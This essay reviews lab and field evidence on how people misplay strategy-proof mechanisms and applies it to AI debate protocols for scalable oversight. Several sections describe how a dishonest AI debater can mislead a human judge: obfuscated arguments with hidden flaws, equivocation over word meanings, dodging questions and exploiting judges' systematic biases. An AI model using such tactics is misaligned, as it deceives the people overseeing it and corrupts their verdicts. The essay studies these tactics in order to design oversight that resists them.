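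In the third pair of games, players chose prizes in a set order instead of bidding, a format economists call a serial dictatorship. The prizes were four sums of money between $0 and $1.25, and Li set the order by giving each player a priority score from 1 to 10. In one version, players took turns picking from the remaining prizes. In the other, they ranked all four prizes at the start and a computer picked for them. Only the version with turns has an obviously dominant strategy.

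The outcome differed from the one dominant strategies would produce in 36% of the games with rankings and 7% of the games with turns. Subjects made errors in 29% of their rankings, most often by putting the second-best prize above the best. The difference in outcomes between the two versions narrowed with practice but stayed large. In the last five rounds, 29% of the games with rankings and 7% of the games with turns still failed to reach the dominant-strategy outcome.

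In 2017 Li ran the same game only once, with 404 new subjects and prizes twelve times as large. The failure rates were 40% and 8%. Subjects who ranked the prizes wrongly earned $2.30 less on average than they would have with an honest ranking. Luyao Zhang and Dan Levin found a rate of 37% in a similar game with rankings, so the 40% figure seems reliable.

These effects are large, and Li found them in all three pairs. But the two games in each pair differ in several ways. A player who chooses in turn in a serial dictatorship can see which sums of money remain. She doesn't need contingent reasoning, but she also doesn't need to understand how a computer would use a ranking, trust it to do so, or wait for the result. Li called the experiment preliminary evidence that obvious dominance correctly sorts mechanisms by difficulty.

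### Doctors and scholarships

Some people say they misreport their preferences even when their careers are at stake. The National Resident Matching Program uses a version of deferred acceptance to assign graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs. In simulations, an applicant had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false ranking, and the program prominently advises everyone to rank jobs in the order they prefer. Yet when Alex Rees-Jones surveyed applicants, 17% said their rankings had not been truthful.

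That figure is hard to interpret. In *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2019) point out that many of these applicants gave reasons such as their family's wishes, which could well count as part of their true preferences. A later experiment by Rees-Jones and Skowronek is more convincing because the experimenters knew which ranking was best. They recruited 1,714 medical students who had just gone through the match and paid them according to how they did in a similar matching task. Of these students, 23% submitted a ranking other than the best one.

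Some university admissions systems list the same degree programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without, which lets researchers spot mistakes without running an experiment. Almost nobody should prefer the version without a scholarship. But some applicants to graduate psychology programmes in Israel and undergraduate programmes in Hungary ranked it higher, even though the scholarships were worth thousands of euros. Others listed only that version. According to Dreyfuss and colleagues, studies in Israel, Hungary and Australia found one of these mistakes in 19% to 35% of the lists that included a programme with funding on offer. Some applicants confirmed their choice even after a pop-up warning.

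Most of these mistakes did no harm, since the applicant would not have won the scholarship anyway. In Israel, 2% to 8% of the mistakes cost the applicant money. In Hungary, 12% to 19% did, and the average loss was $3,000 to $3,500.

The mistakes were also more common among applicants with little chance of funding. Weaker applicants may understand the rules less well, but a reform in Hungary suggests that this doesn't fully explain the pattern. The reform made scholarships much harder to get in some fields, and misreporting in those fields went up. When honest ranking is a dominant strategy, an applicant's chances shouldn't affect how she ranks her choices. Perhaps people take less care over choices that probably won't matter, or don't want to get their hopes up. They may also believe that using their first choice on an unlikely option will hurt their chances at lower choices, as it does under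 some other admission rules.

The field studies are good evidence that people misreport when the stakes are high. They can't show whether an obviously dominant strategy would have helped, because none of these admissions systems had an obviously strategy-proof (OSP) counterpart for comparison.

### Taking the clock apart

In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separate the differences between Li's sealed-bid and ascending auctions by adding intermediate formats. In the usual ascending auction, unlike a sealed-bid one, bidders see a price clock going up, bid live as it rises, and see how many rivals are still in. Of these three features, only live bidding makes the dominant strategy obvious. The number of remaining rivals is irrelevant to a bidder who knows what the prize is worth to her.

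The experiment took place in Berlin in late 2017, with Li's instructions in translation, his random draws, and 66 to 72 participants in each of five formats:

| Format | When people bid | Price clock | Number of remaining rivals | Obviously dominant strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bid | In advance | None | Hidden | No |
| Sealed bid with replay | In advance | Shown afterwards | Hidden | No |
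| Sealed bid with full replay | In advance | Shown afterwards | Shown | No |
| Blind clock | Live | Shown | Hidden | Yes |
| Ordinary clock | Live | Shown | Shown | Yes |

In the two replay formats, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched the price rise on a clock, unable to act further. The computer removed each participant when the price reached her bid. The rules, and so the best strategy, were the same as in an ordinary sealed-bid auction.

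Bidding in the two formats taken from Li matched his data almost exactly, so his auction result replicated well. The results gave less support to the explanation for it. In rounds after the first three, adding the replay to the sealed-bid auction removed about half of the difference in average error between the sealed-bid auction and the ordinary clock. Moving from the replay to live bidding removed another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Showing the number of remaining rivals accounted for nearly all of the rest, close to 40%. Even during a replay, when nobody could act on it, showing that number reduced errors by twice as much as live bidding did.

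The replay mainly stopped people from learning to overbid. In the plain sealed-bid auction, about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, while the figure stayed below 20% in every other format. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch think people soon realise that bidding too low is a mistake but don't realise that bidding too high is one too. Someone who has watched a clock thinks of her bid as a series of small increases from a low starting point and tends to stop at her value or just below it.

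This closely resembles Zhang's comparison of neighbouring bids, and the replay formats can at least partly separate that explanation from Li's. They prompt a bidder to think one step at a time without giving her an obviously dominant strategy, and they provide half the benefit. Neither explanation fits the effect of showing the number of rivals. In an exploratory analysis, participants in the ordinary clock auction bid more accurately if a rival had quit within €2 of their own value in the previous round. Perhaps seeing a rival quit near their value gives people the idea of quitting there themselves.

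Live bidding had a clear advantage in the first round, when the average error was €6 to €10 in the two live formats and €12 to €15 in the three sealed-bid formats. Participants in the replay formats had not yet seen a clock at that point, and they caught up within a round or two. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch suspect that the live formats were just more familiar. They found no early advantage for live bidding in the surcharge auctions, but by then everyone had ten rounds of experience, so those auctions did not test beginners.

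The result therefore counts against Li's explanation mostly for people who can practise and see results. For people who play once, his prediction held in the first round of these auctions and in the one-shot serial dictatorship. Li also reasonably asks in response why presenting an auction as a clock should make the dominant strategy easier to see. An effect of 12% that falls short of significance in a sample of this size could still be real.

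### Mistakes that may be preferences

Dreyfuss and colleagues argue that some people who rank a smaller prize above a larger one do so deliberately, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they are making a mistake. Their argument starts from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. In their model, people measure gains and losses against what they expected, and an applicant's ranking affects what she expects.

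Suppose an applicant can be sure of a place at her local school and has an even chance at a better school, which she values twice as much. She can list the better school first without risking the local place, but then she will half expect to get into the better school and may be disappointed. If she lists the local school first, she knows which school she will attend.

In the model, a school worth *m* that the applicant will attend with probability *p* contributes

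2*pm* − *p*(1 − *p*)(λ − 1)*m*

to her expected utility. The first term combines the value of attending the school with the pleasure of looking forward to it. The second is the cost of uncertainty, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. For an applicant who values the local school at 1 and the better one at 2, the totals are:

| | Better school first | Local school first |
|---|---|---|
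| No loss aversion (λ = 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Losses weigh twice as much (λ = 2) | 2.25 | 2 |
| Losses weigh three times as much (λ = 3) | 1.5 | 2 |

At λ = 3, she does best by ranking the school she likes less first. The model counts gains and losses separately for each school, so missing out on the local school hurts even if she gets into the better one. This strong assumption makes false rankings more attractive.

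Dreyfuss and colleagues tested the model on Li's serial dictatorship with rankings. Subjects knew their priority scores before they ranked the prizes, so they had a good idea of their chances. Among subjects with the three best scores, up to 91% of rankings followed the value of the prizes, compared with at most 61% among those with the three worst. Subjects with the worst scores put the smallest prize first in up to 21% of their rankings, against 3% for the best scores. Some of this could be carelessness, since mistakes cost less when subjects choose late. But loss aversion still fit the data much better than a model in which people make random errors that become rarer as they become more expensive. The best estimate of λ was 2.0, and it was 2.2 in the one-shot game with larger prizes.

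Meisner and von Wangenheim (2021), in *School Choice and Loss Aversion*, independently reached a similar theory. They worked out which false rankings could be best for a loss-averse student, and the most common errors in Li's data are among them. They also show that such a student will choose truthfully if she picks in turn from the remaining places, because she then knows what she can get. Loss aversion therefore predicts the gap between Li's two serial dictatorships as well as obvious dominance does. They don't claim to have replaced the explanation that people misreport because they are confused. Misreporting persists at high stakes and after many rounds of practice, which they take as a sign that confusion isn't the only cause. But advice and training change some people's behaviour, which would be unlikely if everyone were misreporting on purpose.

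If the theory is right, a strategy-proof mechanism may also be less fair than it looks. Among equally good students, those who fear disappointment more or are less confident will apply to worse schools. An official who reads their rankings as true preferences would conclude that they didn't want the better schools.

### Two tests of the loss-aversion account

Experiments designed to test the theory have given mixed results. Dreyfuss, Glicksohn and colleagues (2022), in *Deferred Acceptance with News Utility*, had 500 people play ten simulated school matches each. Of these, 304 had applied to Israeli psychology programmes through a real match of this kind, and the rest were Cornell students. The schools were worth different sums of money. Participants knew the score each school required but not their own scores.

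Each participant played one of four versions of deferred acceptance. Students either applied to schools or received offers from them, and they either submitted a ranking in advance or decided at each step. Loss aversion predicts truthful play in only one version, where offers arrive one after another and the student holds on to the best so far. Participants in that version departed from truthful play in 16% to 19% of cases, regardless of how hard admission was. In the other three versions, the rate was 19% to 22% when admission was easy and 33% to 48% when it was hard.

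Students who applied to schools one at a time did much worse than students who received offers, so deciding step by step was not enough to produce this benefit. Obvious dominance doesn't explain the benefit either. A student who gives up the better of two offers might later receive a third that beats both, so the best result of deviating is better than the worst result of honesty, and the version with offers fails Li's test. That version differs in that the student only has to compare places she could actually have. Loss aversion is one reason that might help, but the choice is also simpler.

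Chen, Katuščák and colleagues (2025), in *Does disappointment aversion explain non-truthful reporting in strategy-proof mechanisms?*, object that tougher competition can also increase errors caused by confusion. Someone who wrongly believes that each school gives its places to those who rank it first has good reason to put a safer school first when competition is strong. To rule this out, they reduced the problem to two schools and no rivals. Subjects ranked the two schools and were certain to get into one. They knew the probabilities that only the better school, only the worse school, or both would have room.

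In one version of the task, the two schools were about equally likely to be the only one with room, so a loss-averse subject would have little reason to misrank them. In the other, the worse school was much more likely to be the only one with room, which would give a loss-averse subject a strong reason to misrank them. Subjects misranked the schools 3.8% of the time in the first version and 7.5% in the second, a difference of 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 8.2). Chen and colleagues argue that this is close to the largest effect loss aversion could have in any matching mechanism. Earlier experiments found misranking rates between 14% and 75%, so loss aversion would account for only a small part of them.

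This test is cleaner, and its result makes it unlikely that most false rankings are deliberate. The upper limit on the deliberate share is less certain outside the laboratory, because missing out on a small sum of money may not hurt the way missing out on a school does.

Honesty was not obviously dominant in this task, because an honest ranking could lead to the worse school and a false one to the better school. Subjects had to think through the cases, and more than nine in ten chose correctly. Most people seem well able to do this contingent reasoning when there are two options and three cases, each with a stated probability. Their mistakes in larger mechanisms may come from having to work out for themselves what the cases are.

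### What a designer can infer

When designers have the choice, they should still usually pick a format with an obviously dominant strategy over one without. Li's subjects did better with such a format in every comparison, and the advantage was largest for beginners. This matters for oversight protocols because many of the people in them will be beginners or will face each kind of question only once. But people can also play well without obvious dominance, as they did in the sealed-bid auctions with a replay, the version of deferred acceptance with successive offers, and the two-school task. When an obviously dominant strategy isn't possible, as is usual in matching and voting, designers can still look for a format in which people compare a few options they can see.

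Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's findings suggest letting people practise and see how their choices lead to results. This is easy in an auction, because the price settles within minutes and the bidder knows what the prize was worth to her. But someone who rates an AI system's answer to a question that nobody around her can settle will never find out whether her rating was right. She could practise on questions with known answers, but we can't learn from auction experiments whether the lesson would carry over to harder ones.

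A designer can counter loss aversion by resolving the uncertainty before players have to choose, which removes their reason for caution. Better explanations won't help players who already understand the rules but want to avoid disappointment. Resolving the uncertainty early matters most for people with a personal stake in the outcome, such as school applicants. Paid annotators have much less to be disappointed about, and Chen and colleagues found only a small effect, so loss aversion is probably a minor problem for oversight.

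People make mistakes even in the best formats. In Li's serial dictatorship with turns, players only had to take the largest sum of money on the screen, and 7% of games still went wrong. In the most successful version of deferred acceptance, players departed from truthful play in a way that loss aversion can't explain in about one decision problem in six. A protocol whose guarantee requires every participant to play her best strategy every time would fail even in games this easy.

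## What debate protocols ask of the judge

In a debate between two AI systems, the judge is the only human player, so any mistakes of the kind people make in laboratory games will be hers. Theorists proposed a series of debate protocols between 2018 and 2026 that reduced her task over time. Under the original rules, she reads a whole argument and picks a winner, whereas in the most recent protocols she answers a short question about one small claim, and the rules determine the winner from her answer.

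### Following one line of argument

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the original game and suggests telling the judge, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

A debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, not when the judge decides to end it. If she is choosing between a holiday in Alaska and one in Bali, she might be sure of Bali until she hears that her passport won't arrive in time, and then sure of Alaska until she hears about the expedited service. Irving and colleagues hope this rule favours the truth because lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true in some settings and not in others.

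"AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to work out which questions a limited judge can decide. The running time of such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the algorithm can solve problems in the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, it can solve problems in NP. If two AI systems with unlimited computing power debate in front of it and both play perfectly, it can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

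Counting prime numbers is one such problem. Suppose Alice says that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. Asked how many fall in each half of the range, she answers 5 up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. Bob points to the lower half, which contains only 4. Alice splits that range into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10, and Bob points to the upper part. After a few more splits, Alice has to say that 9 is prime. The judge has checked some additions along the way, and she only has to notice that 9 is 3 times 3. A dispute about the primes up to a million would take about 20 splits.

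At every split, Bob has to know which part contains the lie. With unlimited computing power he always does.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so some errors may be too hard for them to find. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

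A simple illustration concerns RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptography challenge. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. To argue that it has none, a dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the honest debater has to guess again.

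Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics arguments worried them more because they looked just like honest ones. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by repeatedly choosing a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if his answer is wrong. Eventually he either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

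The judge then sees a long argument that one side calls trustworthy and the other calls flawed without being able to say where. Nearly every step she checks will be correct even if the argument is dishonest. If one step in 100 is false, she can be 99% sure of any step she picks at random, even though the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest physics arguments in which a judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single small claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

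A more careful judge wouldn't solve this problem, because the honest debater can't show her where to look. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if checking steps at random would reveal a flaw. That could be because the argument is short or its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong.

### Checking one disputed step

One way to stop debaters from hiding flaws is to make them write down all their reasoning. In the main protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), one debater, Alice, writes out the complete chain of reasoning behind her answer. The other, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the human checks only that step. If Alice drafts a long legal contract, for example, a person might read only a few sentences of it, and that number wouldn't grow with the length of the contract. An honest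 Bob can find any flaw with about as much work as the original problem required.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. Some problems have no such argument of manageable length.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. She has to estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate. The judge is one of these raters, so her vote alone rarely decides the result.

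The size of that poll depends on a number K, which measures how much small errors in individual judgments can change the final result. K is small for the average of many yes-or-no answers, but large for whether the number of yes answers is odd, because changing a single answer reverses the result. The poll doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires roughly 20 million judgments. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so the figure is a poor guide to how many judgments the protocol would need in practice.

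### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that Alice wouldn't have to write everything out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. That sub-claim becomes the next topic. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points, with more for a larger error.

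Suppose Alice offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the human checks it. If it is true, which happens nine times in ten, Alice gains 0.1 points. If it is false, she loses 0.9. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0,

so the obfuscated argument earns her nothing. If all ten sub-claims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

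In the last round of this protocol, the human answers a yes-or-no question about a small piece of Alice's supposed proof. The rules turn her answer into points, so she never picks a winner herself.

One limit of the protocol is that Bob can defeat a correct argument by being slightly doubtful about many of its parts, so an honest Alice needs an argument that small errors in its parts wouldn't overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability, and they had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version of the paper defined it wrongly. Another limit is that the computation Bob needs grows, by their bound, roughly eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a split, so Alice can only split a claim into a few parts at a time.

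### Testing a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues later replaced Bob's probabilities with a random check. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her answer into *q* sub-claims and says which of them are true. By a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, these must add up to her answer.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit allows, Alice loses.
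4. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random. It becomes the new claim, and Alice splits it in turn.
5. After *d* splits, the human says whether the last sub-claim is true. Alice wins if the human's answer matches hers.

Suppose a claim in social science counts as justified if most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is in fact unjustified, at most half of them do, so Alice has misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob draws a paper at random from the two-thirds she listed, and his chance of picking one she misreported is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4. He doesn't need to know which papers are bad. If he draws 17 papers, he has a better than 99% chance of exposing her.

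Suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim. If just one of those 50 doesn't, she loses the majority, and a random draw from the 50 might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Bob can object that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses without anyone reading a paper, even if her count is right. The rejection means only that she has to find an argument that is less sensitive to a single error.

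The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims such that reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*<sub>i</sub> of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub>, subject to Σ<sub>i∈B</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

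If Alice lists 66 papers out of 99, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she lists 50, each is a sensitive block by itself, and ρ is 50. If her conclusion requires all 99 papers to be sound, ρ is 99.

Bob draws each sub-claim with probability *t*<sub>i</sub>/ρ. Suppose Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers. Correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so those answers form a sensitive block, with a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them. If he does, Alice must defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. Over *d* levels, the human has at least a 1/ρ<sup>d</sup> chance of ending up with a false sub-claim.

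Checking every sub-claim at the bottom would take *q*<sup>d</sup> judgments. This is how the two costs compare if Alice splits each claim into 99 parts and ρ is 4:

| Depth *d* | All final sub-claims (*q*<sup>d</sup>) | ρ<sup>d</sup> | Runs needed for a 99% chance of exposing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 64 | 293 |
| 5 | about 9.5 billion | 1,024 | about 4,700 |

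Each run ends with one judgment, which saves a huge amount of work. But somebody still has to make hundreds or thousands of small judgments about a single difficult question, and a true claim survives only if all of them are correct. A model that predicts human verdicts could make most of these judgments, as Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 to save human time.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by querying it. Between them, they need on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> answers. A protocol that needs far fewer would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgments. If the argument is robust, however, the second debater may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives protocols with a single AI system, and according to Li and colleagues, one of them works when the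 result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgments behind it.

### Is the judge's best move easy to see?

Over enough runs of Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. In a single run it is only approximately dominant, because Bob could do better by going straight to a false sub-claim if he happened to know of one. The protocol still treats the human as an oracle with no strategy.

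Real judges have to choose a verdict, and Shengwu Li's test of obvious dominance can help show when that choice is hard. Neither Li nor the debate theorists apply the test to the judge, so the argument that follows extends their work.

Suppose a judge has read a debate between Alice and Bob on a question she can't settle herself. She earns $1 if her verdict is correct and nothing if it isn't, so a vote for either debater could pay $1 or nothing. The worst result of each vote is below the best result of the other, so neither vote is obviously dominant. This is true even if she is 90% sure that Alice is right. Voting for Alice then pays more on average, but obvious dominance doesn't take into account how likely each result is.

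The mathematics quiz passed the test only because the definition assumes that the player knows what each answer leads to. Treating the truth as a hidden chance event better describes a judge who is unsure.

The judge is also uncertain because everything she has read comes from players trying to win her vote. If Bob left one of Alice's points unanswered, she has to consider whether he would have answered it if it were false, and whether he might have ignored it because it didn't matter. This requires contingent reasoning about two players who may be much cleverer than she is.

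Now suppose she only has to say whether 9 is prime. She can see that it isn't, so the correct verdict is obviously dominant: it pays $1 for certain, and the other pays nothing. She also needs no foresight, because she votes only once. Splitting a question into parts therefore means that the judge no longer has to work out why the debaters said what they said, but she does have to be able to settle the last sub-claim. If she is only 95% sure of it, neither verdict is obviously dominant, just as with the original question.

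What the judge is paid for also matters. When Alice lies about the 66 papers, up to three in four runs end at a paper she reported correctly, and a judge who checks that paper properly has to let Alice win. If the judge's pay depended on the original question, and she suspected that Alice was lying about it, she would have a reason to reject a report she knew was correct. Designers can remove this incentive by basing her pay only on how she judges the sub-claim and, where possible, by not telling her which side of the larger dispute it supports.

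### What the judge still has to be able to do

In theory, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. For a calculation that a circuit with a million logic gates could perform, the verifier must inspect at most about 23 bits.

Short pieces of English, unlike the bits of a formal transcript, often don't have fixed meanings. Barnes and colleagues came across this in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg's displacement would increase and water would spill over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. He could use one meaning to defend the claim that displacement increased and the other to defend the claim that this would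 make the water spill. A judge who saw either claim by itself might reasonably accept it.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which the honest debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack. If its answer conflicts with what the opponent says later, the honest debater can quote both. The judge then has to notice a contradiction, which requires less knowledge of physics than working out how much water an iceberg displaces.

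Someone also has to check that the sub-claims support the conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this, and they let the protocol reject any split that is hard to verify. In their example, a person would have to agree that a majority of sound papers justifies the claim. An expert might object that the papers all used the same faulty data set, but a non-expert might not think of this, and randomly checking individual papers would not reveal that the majority rule was wrong.

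Barnes and Christiano tried to recruit judges who could reason well but didn't know the subject. Workers from an online platform had judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The new recruits had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This screening is sensible for an experiment on non-experts, but it means the results describe unusually careful ones.

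### What to do about unanswered points

In a free-form debate, the judge also has to decide how to treat points that go unanswered. She could follow a fixed rule for them or vote for whichever side seems right after hearing everything.

The judge's own preference and the protocol's rules can lead to different verdicts. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation, Bob recommends Bali, and Alice then changes her answer to Hawaii. A judge who would love to go to Hawaii might vote for Alice. Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska and a debater who switches admits defeat. After training, users may see only the opening answers, so rewarding Alice's switch would not improve the answer they get.

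A sincere vote has the advantage of requiring no theory about the debaters. The instructions are short, and designers can test the judge on questions with known answers. Debaters also find it harder to win on a technicality, such as having the last word. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which uses AI judges and mathematics problems, takes a similar approach. Its instructions tell the judge to decide only whether Alice's original answer is correct and to ignore persuasive language.

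But a sincere vote can be a poor training signal. Suppose Bob proves that Alice lied about one paper, but the judge still thinks Alice's conclusion is probably right. The judge sincerely votes for Alice, and training rewards the lie. The problem is clearer in a debate about how many primes there are up to a million. A judge who can't count them learns very little about the total from discovering that one number on Alice's list isn't prime. The debate settles the question only because of a rule that whoever is wrong about the last number loses the whole debate. Late in training, the first speaker may also be right nearly every time. A judge could then sincerely vote for the first speaker without reading the debate, and the second speaker would have no reason to look for mistakes.

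Barnes and colleagues adopted fixed rules after free-form debates failed. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, and the results were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Under the new rules, each debater makes a short argument and objects to parts of the other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate. She is told to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both sides agree on counts as true, and a debater she catches lying loses.

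Under these rules, the judge looks for a lie, which is probably easier than vaguely weighing two long arguments. The rules also spare her most of the reasoning about motives, because the designer has done it for her, though the designer may have done it wrongly. Barnes and colleagues told the judge that if a debate ended because debaters had conceded every objection, she should assume that she would probably have accepted each of those objections after a full debate. They were fairly sure that this was incorrect. Suppose an honest debater has an 85% chance of winning if she concedes a minor objection, and an 80% chance if she challenges it and that objection decides the debate. The debater does better to concede, and the judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid when it probably wasn't.

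Obfuscated arguments cause a more serious error. If an argument stands unless the opponent finds a flaw in it, the judge treats the opponent's failure to find a mistake as proof that there is none. Nobody can answer a point made in the last turn, so the lack of a reply is evidence for a point only if it was made earlier, and is better evidence the earlier it was made. A good rule would account for how many turns were left, but it is unclear how much weight to give this. Barnes and colleagues also worried that, during training, a judge who looks for a completely honest debater may not reliably reward one who lies less than before.

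The formal protocols avoid much of this by dividing the judge's job in two. In doubly-efficient debate and its successors, a verifier applies the rules and an oracle answers individual questions. The verifier can be ordinary software, so only the oracle has to be a person. Software can follow a fixed rule even when the result looks wrong, which a conscientious person may find hard to do. The person can then give a sincere vote on a small claim, and that vote is also the right training signal. This arrangement seems best whenever debaters can split an argument formally.

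In free-form debates, somebody still has to decide whether an objection was answered. A non-expert judging one will probably do better with a rule whose condition she can check than with general advice about how to interpret silence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, the judge has to count Alice's solution as incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it. The rule will sometimes penalise a right answer, and the judge still has to decide which theorems are advanced, but she doesn't have to guess why Alice left out the proof.

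## Guarantees that allow for human mistakes

Even when software applies the rules of a debate, a person has to answer the small questions at the end, and she will sometimes get them wrong. The theorems covered so far don't account for this, because Li et al. and Brown-Cohen et al. count whatever the human oracle returns as correct. Other theorists distinguish the person's answer from the right answer, and prove guarantees that hold as long as her mistakes stay below some limit.

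### Errors that repeat

Suppose Ruth and Tom judge whether scientific papers are sound, and each is right 80% of the time. Ruth's attention wanders, so she has a 20% chance of error each time she reads a paper. Tom trusts any study with a large sample, so he is always right about 80% of the papers and always wrong about the other 20%. If they judge each paper once, they get the same score.

Now suppose they judge every paper eleven times, starting afresh each time, and we take the majority answer. Ruth's majority is right 98.8% of the time because her errors are random. Tom's is still right only 80% of the time, because his errors are systematic and he gives the same answer all eleven times.

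Many errors are partly random and partly systematic. If a misleading word gives people a 70% chance of getting a question wrong, the majority of eleven independent answers will be wrong 92% of the time. Repeating a question and taking the majority favors the most common answer, so it raises the error rate when that answer is wrong.

Avoiding a systematic error requires changing the question or the person who answers it. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Rephrasing could remove the misleading word, and other raters might not share Tom's faith in large samples. Neither helps with a bias that everyone has under every wording. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that judges' biases are highly correlated across time and between people. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, also connects evaluators'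 biases with systematic error.

Debate can strengthen a false belief. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges false beliefs, reading a debate lowered those judges' accuracy by 1.7 to 12.6 percentage points across several multi-judge protocols.

### Results that survive some wrong answers

One way to tolerate mistakes is to require an ε-robust procedure, which *How to Avoid Debate* defines as one whose output always stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

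Suppose a verdict on a long contract depends on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same if any 1% of them changed. An AI system lists the 10,000 questions with the answers it claims people would give. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't alter an entry later, and proves that these answers lead to its verdict. People then check entries at random. If more than 1% of the answers were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. The number of checks depends on ε, which is 1% here, and hardly at all on the length of the contract.

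Spot checks catch an AI system that misreports what people would say, but not a mistake that people make every time, because the person checking makes it too. The verdict is still right if misreports and human mistakes together affect no more than 1% of the judgments, but spot checks only measure the misreports.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, tries to build protection against human mistakes into the debate itself. Irving starts with a procedure that would give safe answers if people never erred, but would take too long to run in full. Debate avoids most of that work. Irving then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If designers did know, they could presumably handle those questions differently, for example by not asking them.

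Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it, with one extra rule. Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he may replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. The set has to be small. If *R*(*x*) = 1 for the questions he chooses and μ is a probability distribution over questions, then

Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, at equilibrium Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds no matter which ε-fraction of the answers is wrong.

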